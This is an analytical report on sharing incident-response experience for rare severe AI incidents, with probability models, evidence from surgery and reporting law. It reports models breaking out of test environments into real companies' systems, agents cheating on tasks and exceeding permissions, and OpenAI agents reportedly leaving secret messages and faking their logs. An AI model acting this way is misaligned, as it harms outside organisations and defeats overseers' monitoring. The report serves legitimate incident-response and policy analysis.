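# Routing rare AI incidents to responders who have seen them before

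## What severe AI incidents are and who responds to them now

Incident response is the work of containing a harmful event, limiting the damage and recovering from it. Computer security teams, nuclear operators and emergency services have practised it for decades. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) began to need it more recently, as AI models moved from answering questions to carrying out long tasks with access to software tools and networks. A developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank or hospital, that uses an AI system in its own work or products. Responders are the people who contain an incident, investigate it or repair the damage.

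Severe AI incidents are rare at any one company, so most responders have never handled one. Other fields with rare disasters pool experience by setting up shared response teams, lending one another staff, and keeping specialist investigators who go from case to case. Whether AI developers, deployers and regulators could usefully do the same depends first on what counts as a severe incident, how many there have been, and who responds to them.

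### Severe incidents, near misses and incident classes

A severe AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or escapes its operator's authority. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, separates actual and potential harm more sharply. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers. techUK, a British trade association, relays the definition of a serious hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident. The distinction between incidents and hazards suits statistics better than response, because people responding to an unfolding event do not yet know whether it will cause harm.

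Severe incidents happen in different ways. A model may act without authorisation. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People may also use a model for dangerous purposes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company found and shut down. Or an AI system may fail inside a service that people depend on. For example, software that ranks emergency patients could begin to rank them wrongly without anyone noticing. Public examples this serious are hard to find, but *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (Bonifield, 2026) reports a milder case involving Meta as a user of AI. An agent gave an employee bad technical advice, and for almost two hours staff had access to company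 and user data they were not authorised to see.

A lab that catches a model misbehaving in a test can stop the test, but a hospital that has deployed the model cannot stop admitting patients. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, therefore asks more of responders there, who must be able to fall back on manual operation, preserve evidence and coordinate with the vendor while the service keeps running.

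An incident class is a group of incidents similar enough that handling one helps with the next. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives one workable way to form such groups. It sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applies them to ten incidents. One criterion groups incidents that share a root cause within a set period, whether that cause is technical or relates to the model's capabilities or the context of use. A wave of non-consensual deepfakes qualified for escalation only once the researchers assessed the images together. Another criterion identified a near miss, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which did modest harm (2 to 3 on a five-point scale) but could have reached 4 or 5 if anyone had exploited it.

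Responders want to group incidents that share a remedy. Grouping them by cause is a fair approximation, but cause and remedy don't always match. A stolen password and a badly configured network, for example, are different causes that call for much the same work in the first hour. Some harms also fit no class because they are ongoing conditions rather than events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because such a condition has no clear start that a team could respond to, the researchers propose watching for abnormal changes in its rate.

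### Sharing, reporting and response

"Information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in May 2026, sets out the differences, and the table condenses its comparison. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

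| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many-way | One-way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
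| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

One event can lead to all three. Suppose a lab discovers that its model has entered another company's systems. The lab responds by shutting the model down and helping the victim close the security hole. It reports the incident by notifying whichever authority the law names. It shares information by telling rival labs what to look for in their own records. Sharing is usually voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that participants will stop doing it if they fear that what they say will bring penalties or lawsuits. The Forum also favors using voluntary channels for most near misses and early warning signs, and keeping formal reports for events above a clear threshold.

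The Forum recommends narrow reporting thresholds and generous deadlines, which are in its members' interest because reporting laws bind them. Its warning about capacity deserves more trust. The Forum cautions that a duty to report does not by itself ensure that anyone can respond, so institutions should build up staff and protocols in step with the volume and severity of the incidents they expect to receive. A regulator without engineers can record that a model has escaped its operator's control but can do very little about it.

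### Who responds, and with what plans

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the affected developer's technical, legal and security staff lead the response and bring in outside lawyers, forensic consultants and cybersecurity contractors when needed, as well as government agencies in serious cases. OpenAI's response in July 2026 closely followed this pattern. Teams from across the company worked on the response and reported to its executives. OpenAI also worked with outside counsel and experts retained to assist counsel, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately examined why the models had behaved as they did. The victim, Hugging Face, had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

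Some labs have had standing teams for misuse for a while, and their staff see new cases all the time, but no comparable experience has built up with models acting against their own operators. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence group investigates real misuse cases as its regular work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists eight reports that OpenAI published between February 2024 and October 2025 on malicious uses it had disrupted.

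Developers have disclosed their response plans unevenly, and much of the information is self-reported. In answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI described formal plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotas, and said that it could withdraw a model worldwide at short notice. It had done so within the past year, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave more detail, reporting a documented emergency plan, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, at least one full drill in the past twelve months, and the ability to return to an earlier model everywhere within twelve hours. The institute found no information on whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had a framework for reporting serious incidents.

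In its safety policy at the time, Anthropic mostly promised to develop incident procedures rather than describing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's wording, "we will develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios", and notes that the policy gave little detail on what staff would do after a security breach and did not mention sharing information with outsiders during one. Anthropic did commit to running exercises.

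OpenAI had formal plans and rotas by late 2025, but conceded after the Hugging Face break-in that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Part of the problem may be that the tool OpenAI put first in its survey answer, withdrawing a released model, cannot stop an unreleased one running in a test environment. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will specify which behaviours require escalation, which teams must join the response, and who may pause work or approve a restart. If staff paged by a monitoring system cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

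Specialists had seen the gap before the summer's disclosures. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank what the field should do. Shared frameworks and playbooks for incident response came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) makes a related suggestion, that a company in an emergency might call on outside experts vetted in advance. Early vetting is attractive mainly because a company does not have time to do it under pressure.

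### The record of 2026

METR, which tests how capable and controllable AI agents are, has published the broadest count of models misbehaving. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own capability tests and 24 by having an AI agent search public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. The catalogue accompanies METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models.

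Most of the 44 incidents were not severe. In many, the agent cheated on a task or overstepped its permissions. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. Twenty-five incidents combined overreach with some deception, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer review.

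The total of 44 is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. METR picked the 18 as the most interesting from more than 100 cheating solutions, after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's own published model documentation and three from a single OpenAI blog post, so the catalogue mostly reflects which company publishes its incidents. METR also let participants redact material and leave the exercise silently, and it says it cannot rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

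Worse incidents came to light that summer. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. Anthropic initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and says it found nothing else as serious.

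On 5 August, Meta reported that its model had breached one company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. This brings the total to at least nine incidents across four developers. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, in that case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

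Several of the nine incidents clearly form a class. The break-ins at Anthropic and Google happened in test environments supplied by the same contractor, Irregular, where models had unintended internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same security issues were behind similar incidents at other labs. (*AI Security Priorities* has a lead author who works for Irregular.) Irregular says it told the relevant labs in late July. Google publicly confirmed its incident about seven weeks later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had the story. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by a different route, defeating controls that were in place.

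Each company therefore has few incidents on record, with one each at OpenAI and Meta, three at Google and four at Anthropic. Anthropic's responders had less experience than that count suggests, because three of the incidents surfaced together, months after the earliest of them occurred, and the team handled them as a single case. Anthropic later revised its first diagnosis of that case. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had behaved recklessly. Anthropic attributes its initial mistake to its haste to disclose. Inexperience would lead to the same mistake, and there isn't enough public evidence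 to tell which was the cause.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names the difficulty of preparing for unknown future incidents as a main challenge for AI incident response. Nearly every severe incident is unknown in this way to the company that has it. A company's first incident of a given kind is likely to be the first for its responders too, even if people at another lab or a shared contractor dealt with the same thing a month before.

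## How much experience pooling can add

A team that serves six companies will see a rare kind of incident sooner than the staff of any one of them. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of how much sooner, but it doesn't show whether the team will then respond better. Most of the evidence on that comes from surgery and rocket launches, where people count failures carefully.

### The chance of having seen it before

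Suppose that incidents of one class strike each of n companies at an average rate of r a year, independently of one another. Over T years the companies together can expect nrT such incidents. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, puts the chance of no incident at all at exp(−nrT). A team that handles every case for all n companies has therefore seen the class at least once with probability

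1 − exp(−nrT).

This example assumes that each of six companies (n = 6) has one incident of a given class every twenty years on average (r = 0.05), and it covers three years (T = 3). These values are only illustrative, because the public record is too sparse to give real rates. One company's own team can expect 0.15 incidents in three years, so it has a 14% chance of having seen this class of incident. A single team serving all six companies can expect 0.9 incidents, so it has a 59% chance.

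Suppose three teams serve the six companies and share the cases equally, with each new case going to whichever team is free. Each team can expect 0.3 incidents, which gives it a 26% chance of having seen the class. The chance that at least one team has seen it is still 59%, because the companies have had the same incidents as before. But a company that calls a team at random gets an experienced one only 26% of the time. To raise that to 59%, someone has to know which team handled the earlier case and send the new one there, much as ambulance crews drive badly injured patients past the nearest hospital to a trauma centre.

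Pooling and routing therefore bring separate gains. In this example, companies that set up three shared teams but assign cases by availability get only about a quarter of the improvement a single team would give them.

The gain depends heavily on how rare the incidents are. In the table, only the incident rate changes, while the number of companies stays at six and the period at three years.

| Average gap between incidents at one company | One company's own team | Each of three shared teams | Single pooled team |
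|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 8 years | 31% | 53% | 89% |
| 20 years | 14% | 26% | 59% |
| 200 years | 1.5% | 3% | 9% |

A company that has an incident every year learns from its own cases and hardly needs a pool. If a company has one every 200 years, pooling raises the chance that the responders have seen one before almost sixfold, but nine times out of ten the pooled team still won't have. The gain in percentage points is largest when a company has an incident about every eight years.

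The rarest incidents call for pooling experience across more organizations, and deployers are better placed to do this than developers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, but thousands of hospitals and banks could use them. If 200 hospitals shared a response team, and each hospital had one incident of a given class every 200 years on average, the team would have a 95% chance of having seen that class within three years.

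The assumption that incidents are independent is doubtful. The break-ins at Anthropic and Google had a contractor in common, and shared suppliers will probably cause more such clusters. If incidents struck three companies at a time, the six companies would still expect 0.9 incidents in three years, but only 0.3 clusters. The chance that a pooled team had already seen that class of incident when a new cluster began would fall from 59% to 26%. The team could still use what it learned at the first company to help the other two, if the three found their incidents at different times and called for help.

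### Forgetting

Experience also fades as staff leave and systems change. If a team gains experience from *a* incidents per year and loses a fraction *d* of its accumulated experience each year, its experience eventually levels off at about *a/d* incidents' worth, because yearly losses then equal yearly gains.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, estimated how quickly organisations that launch rockets lose what they have learned. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, strategy+business' summary of the research, the organisations still held 89% of their knowledge from failures after a year, but only 34% of their knowledge from successes.

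If responders lose 11% of their experience a year, the six companies' pooled team will in the long run hold the equivalent of 2.7 fresh incidents, and one company's own team 0.45. If they lose 66% a year, the pooled team will hold 0.45 and the company's own team 0.08. So a pooled team that forgets quickly ends up with no more experience than a single company's team that forgets slowly. Drills and good records, the usual remedies for forgetting, could in principle help as much as recruiting more members.

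The calculation also assumes that experience gained at one company is worth as much at another. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, cite research by Argote and colleagues, among others, as finding that knowledge only partly transfers between organisations. If half carried over, the pooled team's 2.7 incidents would be worth about 1.6 to any one member. AI developers build their models and internal tools differently, so some loss seems likely, though companies that share a contractor or use the same type of agent would lose less.

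### Incidents of a new kind

The formulas so far concern a given class of incident, but the next incident may belong to no known class. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking, estimates the chance of this by dividing the number of classes seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a team has records of 20 incidents, and nine of them are the only example of their class, the chance that the next incident is of a new class is about 9/20, or 45%.

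If the 20 incidents could have arrived in any order, the most recent was equally likely to be any of them, and in nine of those 20 cases it would have been the first of its class. The estimate assumes that the next incident is as likely to be the first of its class as the most recent one was. That is optimistic for AI, because each generation of models can do things that earlier ones could not, and may fail in new ways.

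The answer also depends on how finely responders divide incidents into classes. Take the nine break-ins of 2026. If the seven at Anthropic and Google form one class, and the one at OpenAI and the one at Meta each form their own, the estimate is two in nine, or 22%. If all nine form one class, the estimate is zero. Zero is clearly wrong as a forecast for AI incidents in general. The nine came to light together because developers were searching their records for that kind of event, so they are not a fair sample of what can go wrong.

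Novelty limits how much any pool can help. In the example with 20 incidents, experience of the same class is no help in nearly half of the cases, however well the team remembers past incidents or routes calls. More general experience may still help, because a responder who has preserved evidence, shut down an agent and notified a victim can do those things again when the cause is unfamiliar.

### Experience and outcomes in surgery

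The largest body of evidence that more practice is associated with better outcomes comes from surgery. *Hospital volume and surgical mortality in the United States* (Birkmeyer, Siewers and colleagues, 2002) covered 2.5 million operations between 1994 and 1999, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. For each of 14 procedures, six on the heart and blood vessels and eight for cancer, it compared mortality at hospitals that performed it often with mortality at hospitals that performed it rarely.

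Birkmeyer and colleagues found that mortality fell as hospital volume rose for all 14 procedures, but by very different amounts. When surgeons removed part or all of the pancreas, 16.3% of patients died at very-low-volume hospitals and 3.8% at very-high-volume hospitals. For carotid endarterectomy, which clears a blocked artery in the neck, the figures were 1.7% and 1.5%. If experience accounts for the whole difference, treatment at a very-high-volume hospital instead of a very-low-volume one saves one pancreatic patient in eight and one carotid patient in 500.

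Most other studies have found similar results. *Assessing the hospital volume-outcome relationship in surgery*, a literature review, found a statistically significant link between volume and outcomes in 86.6% of the studies it covered. That percentage shows that the link is common, but not how large it is or what causes it.

The causation may run the other way, with doctors sending more patients to hospitals that already have good results. Luft and colleagues (1979) raised this possibility in *Should operations be regionalized?*, along with the possibility that patients differed between hospitals. They also found no relation between volume and mortality for some procedures, such as gallbladder removal. They still concluded that their data supported concentrating certain operations in fewer hospitals, whatever the explanation.

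That conclusion holds for routing but not for pooling. A patient benefits from going to a better hospital whether experience made it good or its quality attracted more patients, and a company with an incident likewise gains from calling the best available team. But a pool is supposed to make responders better by giving them more cases, which works only if experience itself improves performance. If the best hospitals were simply better from the start, sending more cases to a mediocre team would not make it more capable. *Hospital and surgeon volume versus outcomes after colorectal cancer surgery* also warns that some busy providers have poor results, so a roster that ranked AI responders only by the number of incidents they had attended could mislead.

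Changes over time help a little to separate these explanations. HealthDay's *Hospital Volume May Affect Surgical Mortality Rate* reports a study by Finks and colleagues that tracked eight high-risk operations in the United States. Mortality fell for certain operations, and the researchers attribute part of the decline to higher hospital volumes and to more patients having surgery at the busiest hospitals. This strengthens the case for routing more than the case for pooling, because patients who moved to better hospitals would have done better even if those hospitals had learned nothing from treating them.

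*Variation in Annual Volume at a University Hospital Does Not Predict Mortality* comes closer to testing experience itself, because it follows pancreatic operations at one hospital from year to year. Mortality did not track the number of operations the hospital performed each year. This is only mild evidence against learning, since surgeons with a decade of practice will not lose the skill in one quiet year. The article also cites earlier work from the same institution suggesting that low-volume hospitals may import some of the benefits of high-volume ones. If the same is true of AI companies, borrowing a specialist or procedure might help nearly as much as a full shared team.

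Busy hospitals get better results partly through practices that can be written down. A review from the National Academies Press describes volume as a stand-in for other factors that affect care. In one study of heart attack patients, about a third of the survival benefit at high-volume hospitals came from using appropriate treatments, such as aspirin and beta-blockers, which a low-volume hospital could adopt from a checklist. The study did not explain the rest. If AI incident response is similar, a shared playbook would capture part of the gain without a shared team. The review also suggests that volume may matter most when a technology is new and still spreading, as AI agents are.

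The benefit also depends on whether the experience belongs to an individual or an organization. *Relationship between surgeon volume and outcomes* cites earlier research suggesting that the surgeon's experience matters more in procedures that depend on specific skills during the operation, such as carotid surgery, while the hospital's experience matters more when patients need long stays and intensive care, as after lung surgery. A severe AI incident is probably more like lung surgery, since engineers, security staff, lawyers and executives must work together for days or weeks. Lending one experienced responder to an unprepared company may therefore achieve less than lending several people who have worked together.

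Surgeons also usually know which operation they will perform, whereas people responding to an AI incident often start without knowing what has gone wrong. *Does practice make perfect?*, a 1984 study of about 550,000 patients at more than 1,200 American hospitals, covered both patients who had surgery and patients who did not. It found a strong link between volume and outcomes overall, but the evidence for patients who had no surgery was weak and mixed.

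### Learning from failures, one's own and other people's

KC, Staats and Gino studied how 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts learned a new kind of bypass operation, performed on a beating heart, between 1999 and 2009. Their data covered 6,516 operations, and they counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital. They adjusted for each patient's risks, lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and improvements in technology over time. These adjustments make selective referral a less likely explanation than it is in the comparisons between hospitals.

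KC and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a surgeon's past failures was associated with a 76% decline in performance, and a similar rise in past successes with a 46% improvement. Failures by colleagues at the same hospital were associated with a 37.5% improvement, although this result was statistically weak (p < 0.10). The researchers attribute the contrast between the effects of a surgeon's own failures and those of colleagues to a common bias, in which people blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on what those people did. They could not test this explanation directly with their data.

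If the explanation is right, it is a reason to bring in outsiders, because a company's own staff are poorly placed to learn from their mistakes. Anthropic's first diagnosis of its break-ins was wrong, which is consistent with this, but haste could explain the error equally well.

KC and colleagues found that failures at other hospitals had no significant effect on a surgeon's results. This is the most important result for pooling, although they report it only as a check on their method. Surgeons may never have heard about those failures in any useful detail, in which case a shared team could fill the gap. Or lessons from one organisation may be of little help in another, even when people hear them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the hospitals had no shared team to observe.

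Rocketry has examples of lessons that did not reach the people who needed them. SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket failed three times before it succeeded, and The Space Review's *All things old are new again* notes that some of the causes resembled failures of rockets first flown decades earlier. The Space Review also describes formal US Air Force launch failure reports so restricted that even the manufacturers of the failed equipment could not get a copy.

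Madsen and Desai's rocket data seem more encouraging than the surgical data, but the statistical method behind their result has a serious flaw. They found that organisations that had suffered launch failures were less likely to fail later, and they found little learning from success.

Researchers in this field commonly try to predict the outcome of each attempt from two running totals, the number of past successes and the number of past failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried the method on random data in which nobody learned anything. It still produced strong evidence of learning from failure. They trace the problem to two causes:

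- Any record of attempts consists of runs of successes, each ending in a failure. Within a run, the total of past failures stays fixed while the total of past successes climbs until the failure arrives. More successes therefore seem to make failure likelier. The regression compensates by making past failures look beneficial.
- The running totals drift as a random walk does, so the usual thresholds for statistical significance no longer apply. Chance results pass as significant far more than 5% of the time.

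Bennett and Snyder then applied the usual method to American liver transplants. Centres appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the apparent learning was about twice as large when the researchers assigned the deaths at random. They also used a simpler test on more than 111,000 transplants to check whether a death within a day of one transplant changed the risk for the next patient at the same centre. If anything, the next patient's risk rose, by about 0.7 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%. Deaths further back in the previous ten transplants generally made no difference. The test would miss slow learning that builds up over years, and Bennett and Snyder say they have not ruled out learning from failure.

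They name both the rocket study and the heart surgery study as examples of the usual method, but the flaw damages the rocket study more. In random data the method makes failures look instructive and successes look harmful. The rocket result is in the same direction, so much of it could be an artefact. Madsen and Desai's estimates of forgetting are equally suspect, because they come from adding a term for lost knowledge to the same model. KC and colleagues found the opposite pattern in surgeons' own records, which the bias from runs of successes cannot easily explain. The transplant data also support their finding that one failure tends to precede another. However, the significance tests in KC and colleagues' study remain doubtful, and the benefit from colleagues' failures was already only weakly supported.

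### Learning from one or two cases

Even if surgeons do learn from experience, they have far more of it than AI responders will. The surgeons in Massachusetts averaged about 92 of the new operations each over ten years, while the six companies in the worked example would have three incidents among them in a decade. Surgical studies can't establish how much a responder learns from a first or second case.

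In the example, the pooled team has a 59% chance of having seen the class before. It has a 37% chance of having seen it exactly once and a 23% chance of having seen it at least twice, so a typical "experienced" team would be drawing on a single earlier incident.

In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examined how organisations cope with little history. An organisation needs its members to agree on what an event meant and to be right about it, and these aims can conflict. With one case and many possible causes, a team can confidently settle on a wrong explanation. The researchers say that the methods they observed do not guarantee valid knowledge or better performance.

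Pooling makes this problem worse in one respect, because a shared team that draws the wrong lesson spreads it to every member instead of harming just one company. If a shared team had passed on Anthropic's first diagnosis, which blamed the break-ins mainly on operational failure, other developers might have checked their network settings and neglected how their models reasoned. This is a reason to have two or three teams despite the routing problem, as long as they compare notes, because they may interpret the same incident differently.

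March and colleagues describe two ways to learn more from rare events. One is to study an event in detail and from several points of view. The other is to simulate experience by working through events that could have happened but did not. Near misses fall between the two, since they happened and provide much of the same information as a disaster but do much less damage. If responders learned as much from near misses as from full incidents, and there were two near misses for every incident, the pooled team's chance of having seen that class of incident would rise from 59% to 93%, and the chance for one company's own team would rise from 14% to 36%.

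Organisations often fail to learn from near misses. The space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during a 2002 launch, and NASA investigated very little because the mission had succeeded. The same kind of foam loss destroyed Columbia the following year and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes the same danger in aviation, where near misses "may masquerade as success" and breed complacency.

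The surgical figures allow a rough estimate of how much pooling reduces harm. Suppose a team that has seen a class of incident before reduces the harm from the next case by between 12% and 77%. These are the differences in mortality between the busiest and least busy hospitals for carotid and pancreatic surgery, respectively. A single pooled team raises the chance of having relevant experience by 45 percentage points, from 14% to 59%. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in expected harm of between 5% and 35% for that class of incident. With three teams and no routing, the range is about 1% to 9%.

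These ranges are crude and probably too high. They treat the whole surgical difference as an effect of experience, and they assume that responders learn as much from one earlier AI incident as surgeons do from a high volume of operations. They also leave out incidents of a new kind. Still, the lower end is not negligible when a single incident could be very damaging. Three teams without routing also get about a quarter of the benefit that one team does, regardless of the surgical figures.

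The calculations are also based on every incident reaching the team. If the six companies didn't notice or didn't share half of their incidents, the pooled team's chance of having seen the class of incident would fall from 59% to 36%.

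## How an incident becomes known outside the company

A shared team can help only with incidents it hears about. Outsiders learn of AI incidents when a law requires the developer to report them, when the developer chooses to publish, or when somebody else notices first. The Hugging Face break-in became known in the third way. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

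### Who must report what

The EU has two sets of rules for reporting AI incidents. The AI Act's *Article 73* covers systems the law classes as high-risk, including software for hiring, policing and emergency triage. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

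| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Take appropriate measures within 7 days; national authorities must also notify the European Commission immediately |
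| GPAI code | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure disruption; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | The code sets no duty |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model, that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, any appropriate authority | Review reports; publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
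| RAISE Act | Largely as in SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Publish annual reports |

California sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. Only two triggers in the table can apply before anyone outside the company has suffered one of the listed harms. One is the code's cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The other is SB 53's deception clause.

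All the deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a developer that doesn't search its records has nothing to report. Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and signing the voluntary code is one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. A signatory's first report covers the known facts, such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root-cause analysis can wait for the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, with updates at least every four weeks until then. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also wants developers to keep records continuously, because evidence is often scattered or overwritten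 by the time anyone notices an incident.

Article 73 likewise allows an incomplete first report. It also requires companies to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes from later investigators.

None of these rules requires the authority that receives a report to warn other developers or send help. A national authority acting under Article 73 has powers designed for unsafe products, such as ordering a recall. California's annual summary will omit names and could appear a year after the incident. A company can therefore comply with the law without its report reaching any responder who could use it.

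### What the EU postponed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act from 27 July, days before Article 73 was due to apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as postponing the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a product already under EU safety law. The text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and contain most of the duties attached to them. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

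The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act probably covers almost no incidents at present, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. A hospital whose triage software began ranking patients wrongly this winter would struggle to find anyone with a duty to report it under the Act.

The gap may also outlast the postponement. Under the amended text, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Triage software sold to a private hospital in 2027 and never redesigned could stay outside Article 73 indefinitely.

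The authorities are not ready either. Member states had to designate market surveillance authorities by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found in July 2026 that only five had formally notified a contact point, and three more were awaiting final national decisions. The European Commission had not yet issued its final guidance on Article 73. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the reporting duty's first purpose is to provide an early warning system.

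Under the Omnibus, a company that makes both a model and a high-risk system built on it will generally report incidents to the AI Office instead of to national authorities. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the country where the company or its representative is based. This puts more of the reports about the largest developers in one place, which would help anyone trying to spot two incidents of the same class.

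### Whether the 2026 break-ins were reportable

None of the break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. If that reading is right, a shared response team that relied on SB 53 reports would not have heard about any of them.

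The deception clause is harder to dismiss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports METR's finding that OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This happened during an internal test, but Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were apparently trying to cheat on it, which suggests that OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception. The developer is the first to judge whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

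State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents including a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, including its cybersecurity protections during model development.

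Without a report, California had to investigate to get the information. The attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November the state sued under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give details of every incident it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has tested these allegations, but the case shows how slow this route is. Four months after the break-in, the state was suing partly over information that a reporting law could have required within days.

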